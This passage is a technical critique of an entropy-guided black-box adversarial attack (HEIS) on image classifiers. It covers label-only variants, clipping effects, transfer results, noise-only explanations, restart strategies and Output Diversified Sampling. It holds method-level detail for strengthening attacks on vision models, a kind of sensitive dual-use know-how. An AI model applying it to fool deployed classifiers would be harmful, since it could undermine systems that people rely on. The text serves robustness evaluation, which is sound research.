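DeRidder, however, writes that HEIS calculates the entropy of each distribution, which suggests that it computes N separate entropies and then combines them. It could combine them by taking either the mean or the highest value, so the description is ambiguous unless N is 1.

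### A version that needs only labels

As published, HEIS needs scores, although DeRidder calls it decision-based. A comment in his own pseudocode describes the classifier's output as a class distribution.

A label-only version would treat the label of each noisy copy as a vote. Suppose the classifier labels six of ten copies "ship", three "cat" and one "frog". The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

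H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

This is the entropy of the mean, with each copy's output set to 100% for one class. A label-only HEIS has to use it rather than the mean of the entropies, which would be zero for every candidate because an output of 100% has zero entropy.

Votes give a much coarser score than probabilities. With ten copies, the lowest score above zero is 0.33, for a split of nine to one. If each copy has a 1% chance of getting a different label, all ten agree about 90% of the time, and the candidate then scores zero, the same as one whose copies never change label. When the labels do vary, the score also depends on chance. If the true shares were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, repeating the test with ten fresh copies would typically change H by about 0.2. Halving this variation takes four times as many copies.

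Ilyas and colleagues built a label-only attack on a similar idea. It adds uniform noise to the current image many times, records how high the target class ranks among the returned labels, and uses the average as a substitute for the class's probability. To avoid the problem of unanimous votes, the attack starts from an image that already belongs to the target class, then moves step by step towards the original image while keeping the target class among the top labels. It succeeded on 90 of 100 test images but typically needed millions of queries.

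HEIS starts from the original image, where unanimous votes are most likely. A label-only HEIS would probably need a larger μₑ or many more copies per candidate than a score-based one. If DeRidder used probabilities, his results can't show how well the label-only version would work.

### Three images before and after

DeRidder lists the classifier's probabilities for three CIFAR-10 images before and after the attack. The entropies in this table follow from his numbers:

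| | Airplane, ε = 0.031 | Ship, ε = 0.1 | Horse, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True class before | 99.4% | 85.6% | 99.5% |
| True class after | 5.9% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| Top class after | Bird, 82.8% | Cat, 65.1% | Cat, 76.2% |
| Entropy before | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Entropy after | 0.76 | 1.06 | 0.74 |

In the airplane example, the search ends in a fairly confident error, far from a uniform prediction. The margin falls from 5.8 to −2.6, well past the decision boundary. Bird wasn't the most likely alternative at the start, when the network gave it a probability of 0.15%, compared with 0.30% for horse.

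DeRidder says the classifier gives HEIS examples low confidence. That fits his ImageNet results, where the top class typically got no more than 20–30% confidence, but it doesn't fit these three images.

This may be partly because HEIS tries to raise the entropy of the noisy copies, not of the image itself. At ε = 0.031, the noise in a copy has an L2 length of about 5.5, while the perturbation in a new candidate has a length of about 1.6, so the copies differ far more from the candidate than the candidate does from the original. A candidate can score well because the added noise makes the classifier's predictions uncertain, even if its prediction for the candidate without noise is quite confident.

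HEIS also doesn't clip the copies, so they may exceed the budget, though this doesn't matter for the final image. They may also contain pixel values below 0 or above 1, which ordinary image files can't store. An attacker who queries a real service would have to clip the copies and round them to whole grey levels.

DeRidder kept both N and μₑ fixed, so his tests give no evidence that the noisy copies help. An attacker who can see the probabilities could leave them out and query each candidate once. This would reduce the search to 1,000 queries per image, remove the ambiguity about combining entropies and reveal each candidate's label without extra queries. The copies might still be useful, for example by finding changes that also fool other models, but someone would have to test this.

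An attacker who scored the airplane directly should stop at the result in the table, because raising entropy further would now favor steps that undo the attack. Entropy's derivative is largest with respect to the logit of airplane, the true class, at 0.12. It is 0.11 for ship, negative for bird, and about 0.05 or less for each of the other wrong classes.

### Step noise and the budget

At small budgets the candidate noise of 0.1 is too large for the search to improve an image gradually. When ε is 0.031, the first step already pushes about three quarters of the pixel values to the limit, because normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 exceeds 0.031 in either direction 76% of the time. (This ignores the limits of the pixel range itself.)

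If a value is already at the upper limit, adding noise again pushes it further up half the time, and clipping returns it to the limit. About 27% of the time the noise moves it to the lower limit, and the remaining 23% of the time it lands in between. On average, the value keeps only about 24% of its perturbation after one accepted step and about 6% after two.

Selecting the best of ten candidates hardly changes these averages, because each of the 3,072 values has little effect on which candidate is best. Even if the search finds a good pattern of changes, it erases most of it the next time it accepts a candidate. At ε = 0.031, HEIS is therefore closer to drawing about a thousand random patterns and keeping the best one than to improving a single pattern over 100 steps.

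Larger budgets don't have this problem:

| ε | Values at the limit after the first step | Average perturbation that a value at the limit keeps after another accepted step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 76% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 32% | 61% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 80% |
| 0.5 | Practically none | 92% |

DeRidder chose μₚ = 0.1 after trying several values on an undefended CIFAR-10 model. Smaller values weakened the attack, and larger ones didn't strengthen it enough to justify the extra noise. But he ran this test at ε = 0.3, where noise of 0.1 is a third of the budget. At that budget, a value at the limit keeps 87% of its perturbation. He then used the same μₚ at every budget, although keeping the noise at a third of the budget when ε = 0.031 would require a μₚ of about 0.01.

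The linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain FGSM gives a rough idea of how much the noise size matters. In the earlier example, following the gradient's sign raised the total by 0.96. A search that takes the best of ten candidates for 100 steps would raise it by roughly 0.06 with noise of 0.1, and by roughly 0.15 with noise of 0.002, because small changes can add up without constant clipping. In this model, smaller steps make the search two to three times as effective, but still far weaker than following the gradient. Both estimates assume that the search ranks the candidates perfectly, which HEIS can't do with scores from noisy copies.

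DeRidder suggests an adaptive version of HEIS that increases the noise when the search stops finding higher entropy. At small budgets this would make the problem worse, and the noise should probably shrink instead. The Boundary Attack by Brendel and colleagues, a label-only search that moves along the decision boundary, adjusts its step size both up and down. It takes smaller steps if far fewer than half of its sideways steps keep the wrong label, and larger steps if about half or more do.

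Another solution is to change only part of the image at a time. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) also keeps the perturbation close to the limit throughout the search, but each update changes only a square region at a random position. The rest of the perturbation carries over to the next step, so the attack can stay near the limit without losing its earlier gains. DeRidder suggests a similar change for future work, adding noise to smaller areas of the image, although his aim was to make the perturbation less visible.

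## What the tests of entropy-guided search found

At large budgets, HEIS sharply lowered the accuracy of every network DeRidder tested, including networks it had never queried. He takes this as a sign that the search finds weaknesses many networks share. But HEIS also leaves an image full of noise, and noise alone makes classifiers fail. His experiments can't fully separate these explanations, although several of his results suggest that noise is responsible.

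### The networks and images

For CIFAR-10, DeRidder used a wide residual network, a common design for image classifiers, with 38 layers and about 2.66 million adjustable weights. He trained it in four ways:

- without any defence;
- with gradient regularization, which penalises the network during training if small changes to an image greatly alter its predictions;
- with adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data;
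- with TRADES, whose loss has one term for accuracy on clean images and another that pushes the decision boundary away from them.

He trained two copies of each version. He used one to make the adversarial examples and run the same-model test, and the other to run the transfer test.

On ImageNet, he attacked ResNet50, a 50-layer network with about 25.5 million weights. The attack was slow, so he used only 100 images, ten from each of the ten classes in Imagenette, an easily classified subset of ImageNet. Each percentage point in these results is one image. He ran the transfer tests on MobileNetV2, VGG16 and DenseNet201, which have different architectures.

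The only other attack in the thesis is the Boundary Attack, the label-only search by Brendel and colleagues. DeRidder did not run FGSM, PGD or any other gradient attack, so his results can't show whether HEIS finds anything that a gradient attack would miss.

### Results on the attacked networks

HEIS did well at large budgets, but the Boundary Attack did better on both undefended networks:

| Attacked network | Accuracy before | After HEIS | After the Boundary Attack |
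|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 91% | 11% at ε = 0.2 | About 7% |
| ResNet50 | 81% | 73% at ε = 0.1, 22% at ε = 0.4 | About 9% |

On CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack's lead was larger when ε was below 0.2. At ε = 0.1, HEIS made ResNet50 misclassify only eight of the 81 images it had classified correctly.

HEIS often pushed the true class out of the network's five most likely classes, while the Boundary Attack usually left it among them. DeRidder also measured top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among those five. ResNet50 began at 94%. The Boundary Attack left it at about 92%, while HEIS reduced it to about 30% for ε of 0.4 and above.

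On CIFAR-10, accuracy under HEIS levelled off at about 10% however large the budget became, which is close to what guessing would give. As DeRidder points out, a network that gave the same answer to every image would also be right 10% of the time. An untargeted attack that always succeeded would reduce accuracy to zero. We would expect a plateau near 10% if the network's answers no longer depended much on what the image showed.

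He attributes this to the search stalling after about 30 to 50 steps. By then the undefended network's predictions usually had small peaks at two or three classes, most often cat and frog. He suggests that these two may occupy the largest regions of the input space. That would also explain the 10%, since a network that labels most altered images as cats or frogs is correct mainly on images of cats and frogs.

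(The Boundary Attack didn't reach zero either, perhaps because it corrected some images that the network had misclassified at first.)

### Results on other networks

The difference between the attacks was much larger in the transfer tests. On the second copy of the undefended CIFAR-10 network, HEIS examples reduced accuracy from 91% to 15–20% when ε was 0.2 or higher. Boundary Attack examples left accuracy at around 90%, although the two copies had the same architecture and training data.

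HEIS examples made on ResNet50 also worked on the other ImageNet networks, while those from the Boundary Attack had very little effect. These are the HEIS results:

| Network | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 83% to 17% | 98% to 20% | ε ≥ 0.3 |
| VGG16 | 73% to 20% | 89% to 25% | ε ≥ 0.5 |
| DenseNet201 | 86% to 30% | 96% to 45% | ε ≥ 0.5 |

MobileNetV2 was at 17% by ε = 0.3, whereas ResNet50, the network HEIS had queried, was still at 22% at ε = 0.4. This is unexpected, since an attack usually weakens when it is transferred to another network.

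### Results on defended networks

The three defences helped, but at large budgets HEIS still did a lot of damage:

| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy before | Same-model test | Transfer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient regularization | 91% | At most 32% for ε ≥ 0.2 | At most 23% for ε ≥ 0.4 |
| Adversarial training | 92% | At most 36% for ε ≥ 0.2 | At most 25% for ε ≥ 0.4 |
| TRADES | 87% | At most 33% for ε ≥ 0.2 | At most 31% for ε ≥ 0.3 |

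The Boundary Attack reduced the accuracy of all the attacked networks to roughly 8–10%, but in the transfer tests its examples left every defended network above 80%.

DeRidder writes in his abstract that HEIS breaks three state-of-the-art defences. This claim is hard to accept because a budget of 0.2 is more than six times the usual 0.031. He found that transferred HEIS examples did about as well at 0.031 as Boundary Attack examples, so the defended networks must have kept roughly 80% accuracy or more.

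It is also unclear how strong the defences were. Adversarial training normally lowers accuracy on clean images. Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, report clean accuracy of 87.3% for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and 96.2% for an ordinary one. DeRidder's adversarially trained network had slightly higher clean accuracy than his undefended one. This is possible, but it casts doubt on whether the training made the network robust. A PGD test at ε = 0.031 would have resolved that doubt.

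### The case for shared features

DeRidder suggests that HEIS examples transfer because they obscure features that several networks rely on. His argument can be made stronger.

An attack that pushes an image just across one network's decision boundary can exploit details peculiar to that network. To raise entropy, an attack must instead make the network less confident in the true class without making it equally confident in another, and the obvious way to do this is to weaken the evidence for the true class. If networks trained on the same data use similar evidence, weakening it should harm all their predictions. The noisy copies may also help, because a perturbation that works only with exact pixel values would score poorly once HEIS adds more noise to it. The search should therefore favour perturbations that don't depend on such detail.

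The top-5 results fit this account. HEIS pushed the true class far down the list of predictions on four networks with different architectures, as we would expect if the evidence for that class were gone.

Random noise also obscures features that networks share, such as edges and textures, so it would also transfer between networks and lower top-5 accuracy. Both explanations may therefore be right that the attack obscures shared features. The difference between them is whether choosing candidates by entropy does more damage than adding the same amount of noise without choosing.

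DeRidder concedes that CIFAR-10 images start to become unrecognisable at around ε = 0.5 and that ImageNet images are noticeably noisy at 0.4, but argues that in many automated systems no person would see them. That is reasonable, but if visible noise is acceptable and noise alone is enough to fool the classifier, the attacker doesn't need to query anything.

### How noisy a HEIS image is

We can estimate the amount of noise from the settings, with the same assumptions about pixel scale and variance as before. The table gives the root-mean-square change per pixel value, ignoring the selection of candidates and the limits of the pixel range:

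| ε | After one accepted step | After many accepted steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

Clipping determines the size of the perturbation at small budgets, but the number of accepted steps matters more at large ones because the noise needs several steps to build up. This may be another reason why accuracy stops falling at high ε, because the search stops adding noise once it rejects every new candidate, even if the budget allows more.

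### Measured accuracy under random noise

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on images with Gaussian noise and tested them on new images with the same amount of noise. Accuracy was 90.4% at a standard deviation of 0.075, 77.5% at 0.15 and 62.2% at 0.25. An ordinary network in the same study had 95% accuracy on clean images.

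So noise of about the size that HEIS reaches at ε = 0.2 lowers a network's accuracy by more than 15 points, even when the network has been trained on exactly that noise. DeRidder's undefended network had no such training and would presumably have done much worse.

Ordinary networks lose a lot of accuracy in noise. Ford and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on a public benchmark of corrupted images, which applies each kind of corruption at five strengths. Average accuracy was 63%, 59% and 53% for three kinds of random noise. On ImageNet, an ordinary InceptionV3 network fell from 75.9% on clean images to an average of 40.3% under Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues don't give the standard deviations for the five strengths, so these averages can't be matched to particular HEIS budgets, but they show that random noise can lower accuracy by about 35 points without any search.

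Noise has much less effect when it is small. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) found that the labels of clean images are highly robust to Gaussian noise, even when much smaller adversarial changes would alter them. The noise explanation is therefore plausible for HEIS at ε = 0.2 and above, but much less plausible at 0.031.

Noise could also explain part of what the defences achieved. On shot noise, one of three kinds of noise in the CIFAR-10 benchmark, Ford and colleagues measured 59.3% accuracy for the ordinary network and 82.8% for an adversarially trained one. Averages reported by Lopes and colleagues imply that their adversarially trained network made nearly 40% fewer errors than the ordinary one on noise, but about 16% more on other corruptions such as fog. An adversarially trained network should therefore withstand HEIS better than an undefended one, whether HEIS works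 by search or by noise.

### Random noise and the nearest error

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) estimated theoretically how much larger a perturbation in a random direction must be than the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label. If the decision boundary is fairly flat, the random perturbation must be larger by a factor on the order of √d, where d is the number of pixel values. √d is 55 for CIFAR-10 and about 400 for ImageNet images.

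Noise with a standard deviation of σ has an L2 length of about σ√d, so the factor √d cancels, and random noise starts to cause misclassification roughly when σ is as large as the L2 distance from the image to the nearest misclassified point. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) extends the analysis to other kinds of noise, including uniform noise that is limited at each pixel, which is closer to what HEIS adds at small budgets.

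Ford and colleagues use an exact version for a flat boundary. If a share μ of noisy copies is misclassified, the nearest error lies at the distance

D = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, D is 0.23. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 image at that σ is 5.54 away from the original, more than 20 times as far. Real networks don't have flat boundaries, but the formula described most of the test images in the study well. For one CIFAR-10 image, about 1.7% of copies were misclassified at σ = 0.05, which puts the nearest error at 0.11. PGD found one at 0.12.

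We can rearrange the formula to estimate how often random noise of HEIS's size would make the network mislabel that image. Using the last column of the table above, we get about one draw in 100,000 at ε = 0.031, 7% of draws at ε = 0.1 and 20% at ε = 0.2. These percentages are rough, because other images have nearer or more distant errors and a real network has many boundaries, but the increase from 0.031 to 0.2 is still useful. A large drop in accuracy at 0.031 would be good evidence for the search, since noise alone would rarely cause it, whereas the same drop at 0.2 would be much weaker evidence.

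HEIS succeeded on some images at a budget of 0.031, including the airplane misclassified as a bird, but DeRidder gives the overall accuracy at that budget only as a point on a graph. The figures he highlights come from budgets where noise lowers accuracy a lot.

### What selection could add

Selection can in principle make an attack much stronger. Fawzi and colleagues also studied an attacker who can combine m random directions in the best possible way. This reduces the distance to an error from about √d times the smallest possible distance to about √(d/m) times. They tested this prediction on four networks, using 1,000 images for each, and the measured distances were within 10% of it on average, even when m was only 1% of d.

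HEIS draws about 1,000 random directions per image. For CIFAR-10, the best combination of that many directions should reach an error at less than twice the smallest possible distance, so HEIS is limited because it wastes most of the directions, not because they are random. It keeps one candidate in ten and uses no information from the other nine, and at small budgets clipping soon removes much of what it has kept.

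The ResNet50 result at ε = 0.1 suggests that HEIS gains little from its selection. If an image's nearest error is at a distance of 0.2, the flat-boundary formula gives an error rate of about 0.6% with noise of 0.08, so a thousand random draws would almost certainly include a misclassified one. An attacker who checked the label of each draw and kept the first wrong one should succeed on most such images. But HEIS uses at least 1,000 queries per image and reduced accuracy by only eight points. Increasing the number of candidates per step from 10 to 100, which adds selection but hardly any noise, left accuracy at 73%.

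### The test with fewer steps

DeRidder also ran HEIS on ResNet50 at ε = 0.5 with fewer steps, to see whether the attack would still work with less computation. The results are relevant to the noise explanation too.

After five steps, the accuracy of ResNet50, whose outputs guided the search, had fallen 33 points, from 81% to 48%. On the same images, the accuracy of MobileNetV2, which played no part in the search, had fallen 53 points, from 83% to 30%. Five steps give the search very little opportunity to select, but they can add noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.22.

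If the search were exploiting weaknesses particular to ResNet50, ResNet50's accuracy should have fallen more than MobileNetV2's. The simplest explanation is that MobileNetV2 is less robust to noise. After 15 steps, accuracy was 36% for ResNet50 and 34% for VGG16, which had started at 73%. DenseNet201, the most accurate of the four on clean images, took 25 steps to fall below 50%. The drop in accuracy seems to have depended more on the network than on whether HEIS had queried it.

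The shared-features explanation could still hold if MobileNetV2 relies more heavily on whichever features HEIS obscured, and results from 100 images can't rule this out. But that would explain the results equally well if unselected noise had obscured those features.

More steps lowered accuracy further and raised average entropy, which went from about 0.38 to over 0.60 in the first 30 steps on the TRADES network. HEIS therefore finds images with higher entropy, as intended, but selection may not have caused the loss of accuracy, because the later images also contained more noise. DeRidder notes that stopping earlier gave visibly cleaner images.

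On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, HEIS examples at ε = 0.2 and above cut accuracy to about 10% on the copy that HEIS queried and to 15–20% on the other copy. Only that gap of five to ten points is specific to the queried copy. The remaining loss of 70 points or more could come from the search finding features that the two copies share, from plain noise, or from both.

### Why the Boundary Attack is a poor comparison for transfer

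HEIS's best results are in the transfer tests, but the Boundary Attack is bound to do badly in those tests because it keeps moving its misclassified image closer to the original. If the attack works well, the final image is just beyond the boundary of the network it was run against. A second network will have a slightly different boundary, so it will often classify the image correctly.

After the Boundary Attack, ResNet50 still had the true class among its top five for about 92% of images, which shows how little the attack changes. HEIS doesn't try to reduce the distance from the original image and may use the whole budget, so the transfer tests compare an attack that minimizes the perturbation with one that doesn't.

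A fairer test would compare the two attacks at the same perturbation length. The attacker could extend the Boundary Attack's perturbation in the same direction until it was as long as the one from HEIS. Even a short extension may greatly increase the probability the network gives to the wrong class. In one example from Ford and colleagues, PGD moved an image by 0.12, and the network gave a wrong class 61.4% probability. Moving the image another 0.07 in the same direction raised that probability to 99%. By comparison, a HEIS perturbation on CIFAR-10 is between 5 and 8 long at ε = 0.2.

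PGD at the same ε would be an even better comparison, since it also uses the whole budget. If HEIS examples transferred better than PGD examples of the same size, that would be evidence for the entropy criterion.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

The thesis has no noise-only control, but one would be easy to add. A tester could run HEIS as published and record how many new candidates it accepts for each image. A second run would accept the same number but choose them at random. The two versions of each image would then contain about the same amount of noise, so any difference in accuracy would come from selecting by entropy. The tester should measure this difference on the attacked network and on the others, because selection might help against only the attacked network or only the others.

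Both sets of images also need identical processing. Ford and colleagues found that an InceptionV3 network trained on noisy images had 57% accuracy under the strongest Gaussian noise when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% on the benchmark's compressed JPEG files, even though the two versions look almost the same to a person.

Another useful test would be to attack a network trained on Gaussian noise. An ImageNet network that Ford and colleagues trained this way was 74.2% accurate on clean images and 65.2% accurate on images with noise of standard deviation 0.4. They also found that training on noise improves robustness to noise more than it increases the distance to the nearest error, while adversarial training does the reverse. A network like this should withstand HEIS well if HEIS works mainly by adding noise, but if the search matters, HEIS should still reduce the network's accuracy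 far more than random noise of the same size.

No published replication of HEIS seems to include either test. Later theses at the Naval Postgraduate School focused on defences instead. They include Kallis's *Detecting and Defending Against Different Families of Adversarial Example Attacks* (2023) and Andrianopoulos's *Exploring Neural Network Defenses with Adversarial Mixup* (2023).

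## Choosing starting points and the number of restarts

"Starting point" has several meanings in this literature. A restart is a full, independent run of an attack from a new starting point. In HEIS, the starting points are the candidates that the search compares within one step, so a search with ten of them is still a single run. In a label-only attack, the starting point is an image that the classifier already mislabels, and the search moves from it towards the original. These choices affect an attack's efficiency and success quite differently.

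### How success grows with restarts

Suppose that one run of an attack succeeds on an image with probability p. If the runs are independent, the probability that at least one of R runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^R

The value of p differs between images, and an average doesn't show how much. An image with p = 0.2 needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of success, and one with p = 0.001 needs almost 3,000. The table compares a test in which half the images have p = 0.2 and half have p = 0.001 with one in which every image has p = 0.1005, the average of those two values.

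| Runs per image | Success, mixed images | Success, identical images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 45% | 65% |
| 20 | 50% | 88% |
| 100 | 55% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 100% |

A single run per image can't distinguish the two cases. Putting the average p into the formula overestimates the success of several restarts whenever p varies, because many of the extra runs go to easy images that are already misclassified and few help with the hard ones.

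The mixed images also show why a flat curve can be misleading. Every image in this example has an adversarial example that the attack would eventually find, so the true robust accuracy is zero. But the measured value is still 45% after 100 runs, and success rises by only about five points between 20 and 100 runs, so the tester might conclude that the attack has found nearly everything it can.

Averaging success over runs causes a different error, because it overstates robustness. In ten runs on the mixed images, the attack succeeds on an average of 10% of the images per run, but it succeeds at least once on 45% of them. An image should count as robust only if the attack fails on it in every run. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) first reported average success over several PGD runs, then repeated the attack with three random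 starts per image. Success rose, but the comparison between the two types of network stayed the same.

It is better to record how many runs succeed on each image, which gives an estimate of p, the probability that a single run succeeds. If 3 of 20 runs succeed, p is roughly 0.15. If none of the 20 succeed, p may still be as high as 0.14, at 95% confidence. After five or ten runs on every image, the tester can continue with only the images on which no run has succeeded. If the tester drops each image after the first successful run, 100 restarts on the mixed images take about 50 runs per image on average.

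The formula doesn't help when p is zero. If the gradients or scores point the search in the wrong direction from every starting point it might draw, more restarts will fail in the same way.

### What restarts have added in practice

For PGD on adversarially trained networks, extra restarts often change the result only slightly. *MemLoss* (2025) reports that more steps or more restarts reduced the robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network only nominally, and takes this as a sign that the attack was close to its full strength and that the network did not mask its gradients. The mixed example shows that this inference is weak, since the curve can flatten while hard images remain. (*MemLoss* also used Croce and Hein's ensemble of attacks, so its robustness results don't depend on this check alone.)

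Restarts may matter even less for ranking models. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) ranked 20 image encoders under ten-step PGD, once with one restart and once with five. The two rankings had a correlation above 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. "Five restarts" meant ten PGD runs, because the test repeated the restarts for each of two step sizes. Papers should therefore state the total number of runs.

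A tester with a fixed amount of computing time must also choose between more runs and longer ones, and the attack that is stronger at one run length may not be stronger at another. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compared two gradient attacks, ACG and a modified version called ReACG. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ReACG was stronger with up to about 200 iterations, but ACG was stronger with 400 or more. On ImageNet, ReACG was stronger at every length tested.

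Some long runs are wasted because PGD with a fixed step size can return to an image it has already visited and then repeat the same loop. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) ends a run once further steps can no longer change the label. On several ImageNet models, this often cut the number of iterations by a factor of ten without weakening the attack. The same paper reports that the standard PGD code in three popular libraries keeps running even after it finds an adversarial example. A tester could use the time saved by stopping early for restarts.

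HEIS runs once per image and adds fresh noise at each step, so it doesn't fall into exact loops, but it usually stalls after 30 to 50 steps. At large budgets, two runs of 50 steps would take as much computation as one run of 100 and give the attacker two chances. At ε = 0.031, restarting would make little difference, because clipping already erases most of the previous perturbation each time the search accepts a candidate.

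### Starting points that spread the outputs

Restarts work best when they lead the attack to different places. Starting points drawn uniformly from within the perturbation budget have very different pixel values, but the network's outputs for them may be almost the same because the effects of random changes mostly cancel out.

Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, proposed a remedy called Output Diversified Sampling, or ODS. The attacker draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class, written together as w, and computes

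v(x, w) = ∇ₓ(wᵀf(x)) / ‖∇ₓ(wᵀf(x))‖₂

where f(x) is the list of logits. The numerator is the gradient of a randomly weighted sum of the logits, and the denominator scales it to length 1. To make a starting point for an L∞ attack, the attacker begins at a random point within the budget and repeats the step

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + η · sign(v(xₖ, w)) )

where Π again returns the image to the budget. Two steps with η = ε are usually enough. The attacker then runs PGD from the result and draws a new w for the next restart.

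If w were −0.9 for ship, 0.8 for frog and near zero for the other classes, these two steps would lower the ship photograph's ship logit and raise its frog logit. Another w might raise the truck logit, or even the ship logit. Some directions are unhelpful because they don't depend on the true label.

Tashiro and colleagues measured how much an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's outputs varied across ten starting points for each of 100 images. The average distance between the logits of two starting points was 6.41 with ODS and 0.38 with uniform sampling. Two ordinary PGD steps gave only 0.43, so the increase comes from the random directions and not just from following a gradient.

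They then compared the starting points with equal computation. Each PGD attack used 20 restarts, and the two ODS steps replaced two of the PGD steps. On the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy was 46.06% with uniform starts and 44.45% with ODS. The difference was 1.2 points on ImageNet and only 0.1 on MNIST.

The CIFAR-10 result took 400 gradient steps per image, whereas an earlier, carefully tuned PGD attack took 180,000 to reach 44.51%. Varying the number and size of the ODS steps changed the average accuracy by at most 0.05 points, so the method needs little tuning.

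Some other defences lost much more accuracy. These are the results for six published CIFAR-10 defences at ε = 8/255:

| Network | One PGD run | 20 uniform restarts | 20 ODS restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62.6% | 61.9% | 57.4% |
| B | 61.2% | 60.8% | 59.9% |
| C | 59.7% | 56.5% | 39.5% |
| D | 50.6% | 49.9% | 47.6% |
| E | 47.2% | 46.4% | 44.2% |
| F | 47.7% | 47.1% | 45.1% |

Network A is a good example of a misleadingly flat curve. Going from one uniform start to 20 lowered its accuracy by less than a point, but ODS lowered it by another 4.5. The ranking changed as well. Network C was third under uniform restarts and last under ODS, and A and B changed places. A ranking can therefore be stable under more restarts of the same kind and still be wrong. (One possible cause of such gaps is imbalanced gradients, where one part of the loss dominates the gradient and sends most runs in the same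 poor direction.)

ODS needs several restarts to be useful. Tashiro and colleagues found that its first run was sometimes worse than a run from a uniform start. This could happen if, in the mixed example, ODS halved p for the easy images, from 0.2 to 0.1, but raised it for the hard ones from 0.001 to 0.05. By the restart formula, success in a single run would fall from 10% to 7.5%, while success in 20 runs would rise from 50% to 76%.

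### Borrowing gradients from another network

ODS is not gradient-free, because v is a gradient. An attacker who can't compute v on the target must compute it on a surrogate, a different network whose gradients are available, and use it as a search direction on the target.

Tashiro and colleagues tested this with the Simple Black-box Attack (SimBA), a score-based search that adds or subtracts one direction at a time and keeps the change if the loss rises. They attacked ResNet50 on 300 ImageNet images, using four other networks as surrogates.

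| SimBA directions | Average queries, untargeted | Average queries, targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of wave patterns | 909 | 7,114 |
| ODS from four surrogates | 242 | 3,503 |

The resulting perturbations were also about half as large. But the surrogates must have learned something relevant, because untrained networks with random weights did not produce diverse outputs on the target. The gain also depends on the attack and the norm. In untargeted L∞ attacks, the best ODS method needed 78 queries on average, while Square Attack needed 60 without any surrogate.

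The query counts leave out the work of obtaining and training the surrogates. They are a reasonable measure of effort for an attacker who already has similar networks, but not for a direct comparison with HEIS, which uses only the target's outputs.

DeRidder suggests combining HEIS with gradient attacks in either order. A tester could use HEIS images as starting points for PGD, but each image takes 1,000 × N queries, while ODS takes two gradient steps. Anyone able to run PGD on the target can also compute ODS, so HEIS starts would need to be much better to justify the extra queries. If HEIS started from another attack's adversarial example, clipping would quickly destroy the example's pattern at small budgets, and the search for higher entropy could restore the correct label.

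### The first image in a label-only attack

In an untargeted label-only attack such as the Boundary Attack, the starting image can be anything the classifier labels differently from the original, such as noise or a photograph of another object. A targeted attack must start from an image that the classifier assigns to the target class.

Tashiro and colleagues started their targeted attacks from randomly chosen images with the target label. The table gives the median L2 length of the perturbations on ResNet50:

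| Attack | After 1,000 queries | After 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 45.07 | 4.30 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | 73.94 | 27.05 |
| With ODS directions, untargeted | 7.57 | 0.57 |
| With ODS directions, targeted | 27.24 | 3.76 |

When an attack has made few queries, most of the remaining distance between the adversarial image and the original comes from the starting image. The starting point explains only part of the difference between targeted and untargeted attacks, because a targeted attack must also stay within one class as it moves.

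ODS here changes the search directions but leaves the starting image the same. It helped even when the surrogates were trained on unrelated data. Using five small networks trained on 100 other ImageNet classes reduced the untargeted median after 10,000 queries from 4.30 to 0.98.

A tester can rely less on a lucky first image by trying several. For each one, the tester runs a binary search along the straight line to the original image to find a point where the label changes. Ten queries locate such a point to within about a thousandth of the starting distance, so 100 first images take about 1,000 queries. The tester then runs the full attack from the few points closest to the original, because the closest one may not lead to the nearest adversarial example. For attacks that minimise distance, the tester keeps the smallest successful perturbation from all the restarts.

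If a surrogate is available, an adversarial example made on it can also serve as the starting image, provided the target model misclassifies it. A score-based attack can start from the example even if the target classifies it correctly. Tashiro and colleagues started a score-based attack from images made by a transfer attack, and it performed about as well as a leading method built for the same purpose.

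### More candidates in each step

DeRidder expected HEIS to become stronger with more candidates per step, P, because a larger sample should contain images with higher entropy. He tested this on ResNet50 at ε = 0.1 with 100 images:

| Candidates per step, P | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class ranked first | 73% | 70% | 70% | 73% |
| True class in the top five | 82% | 83% | 83% | 82% |

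With 100 images, an accuracy of 73% has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The test could also have missed a real improvement of a few points. But DeRidder found no useful gain on the undefended CIFAR-10 network either, at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0. He calls this his most surprising observation.

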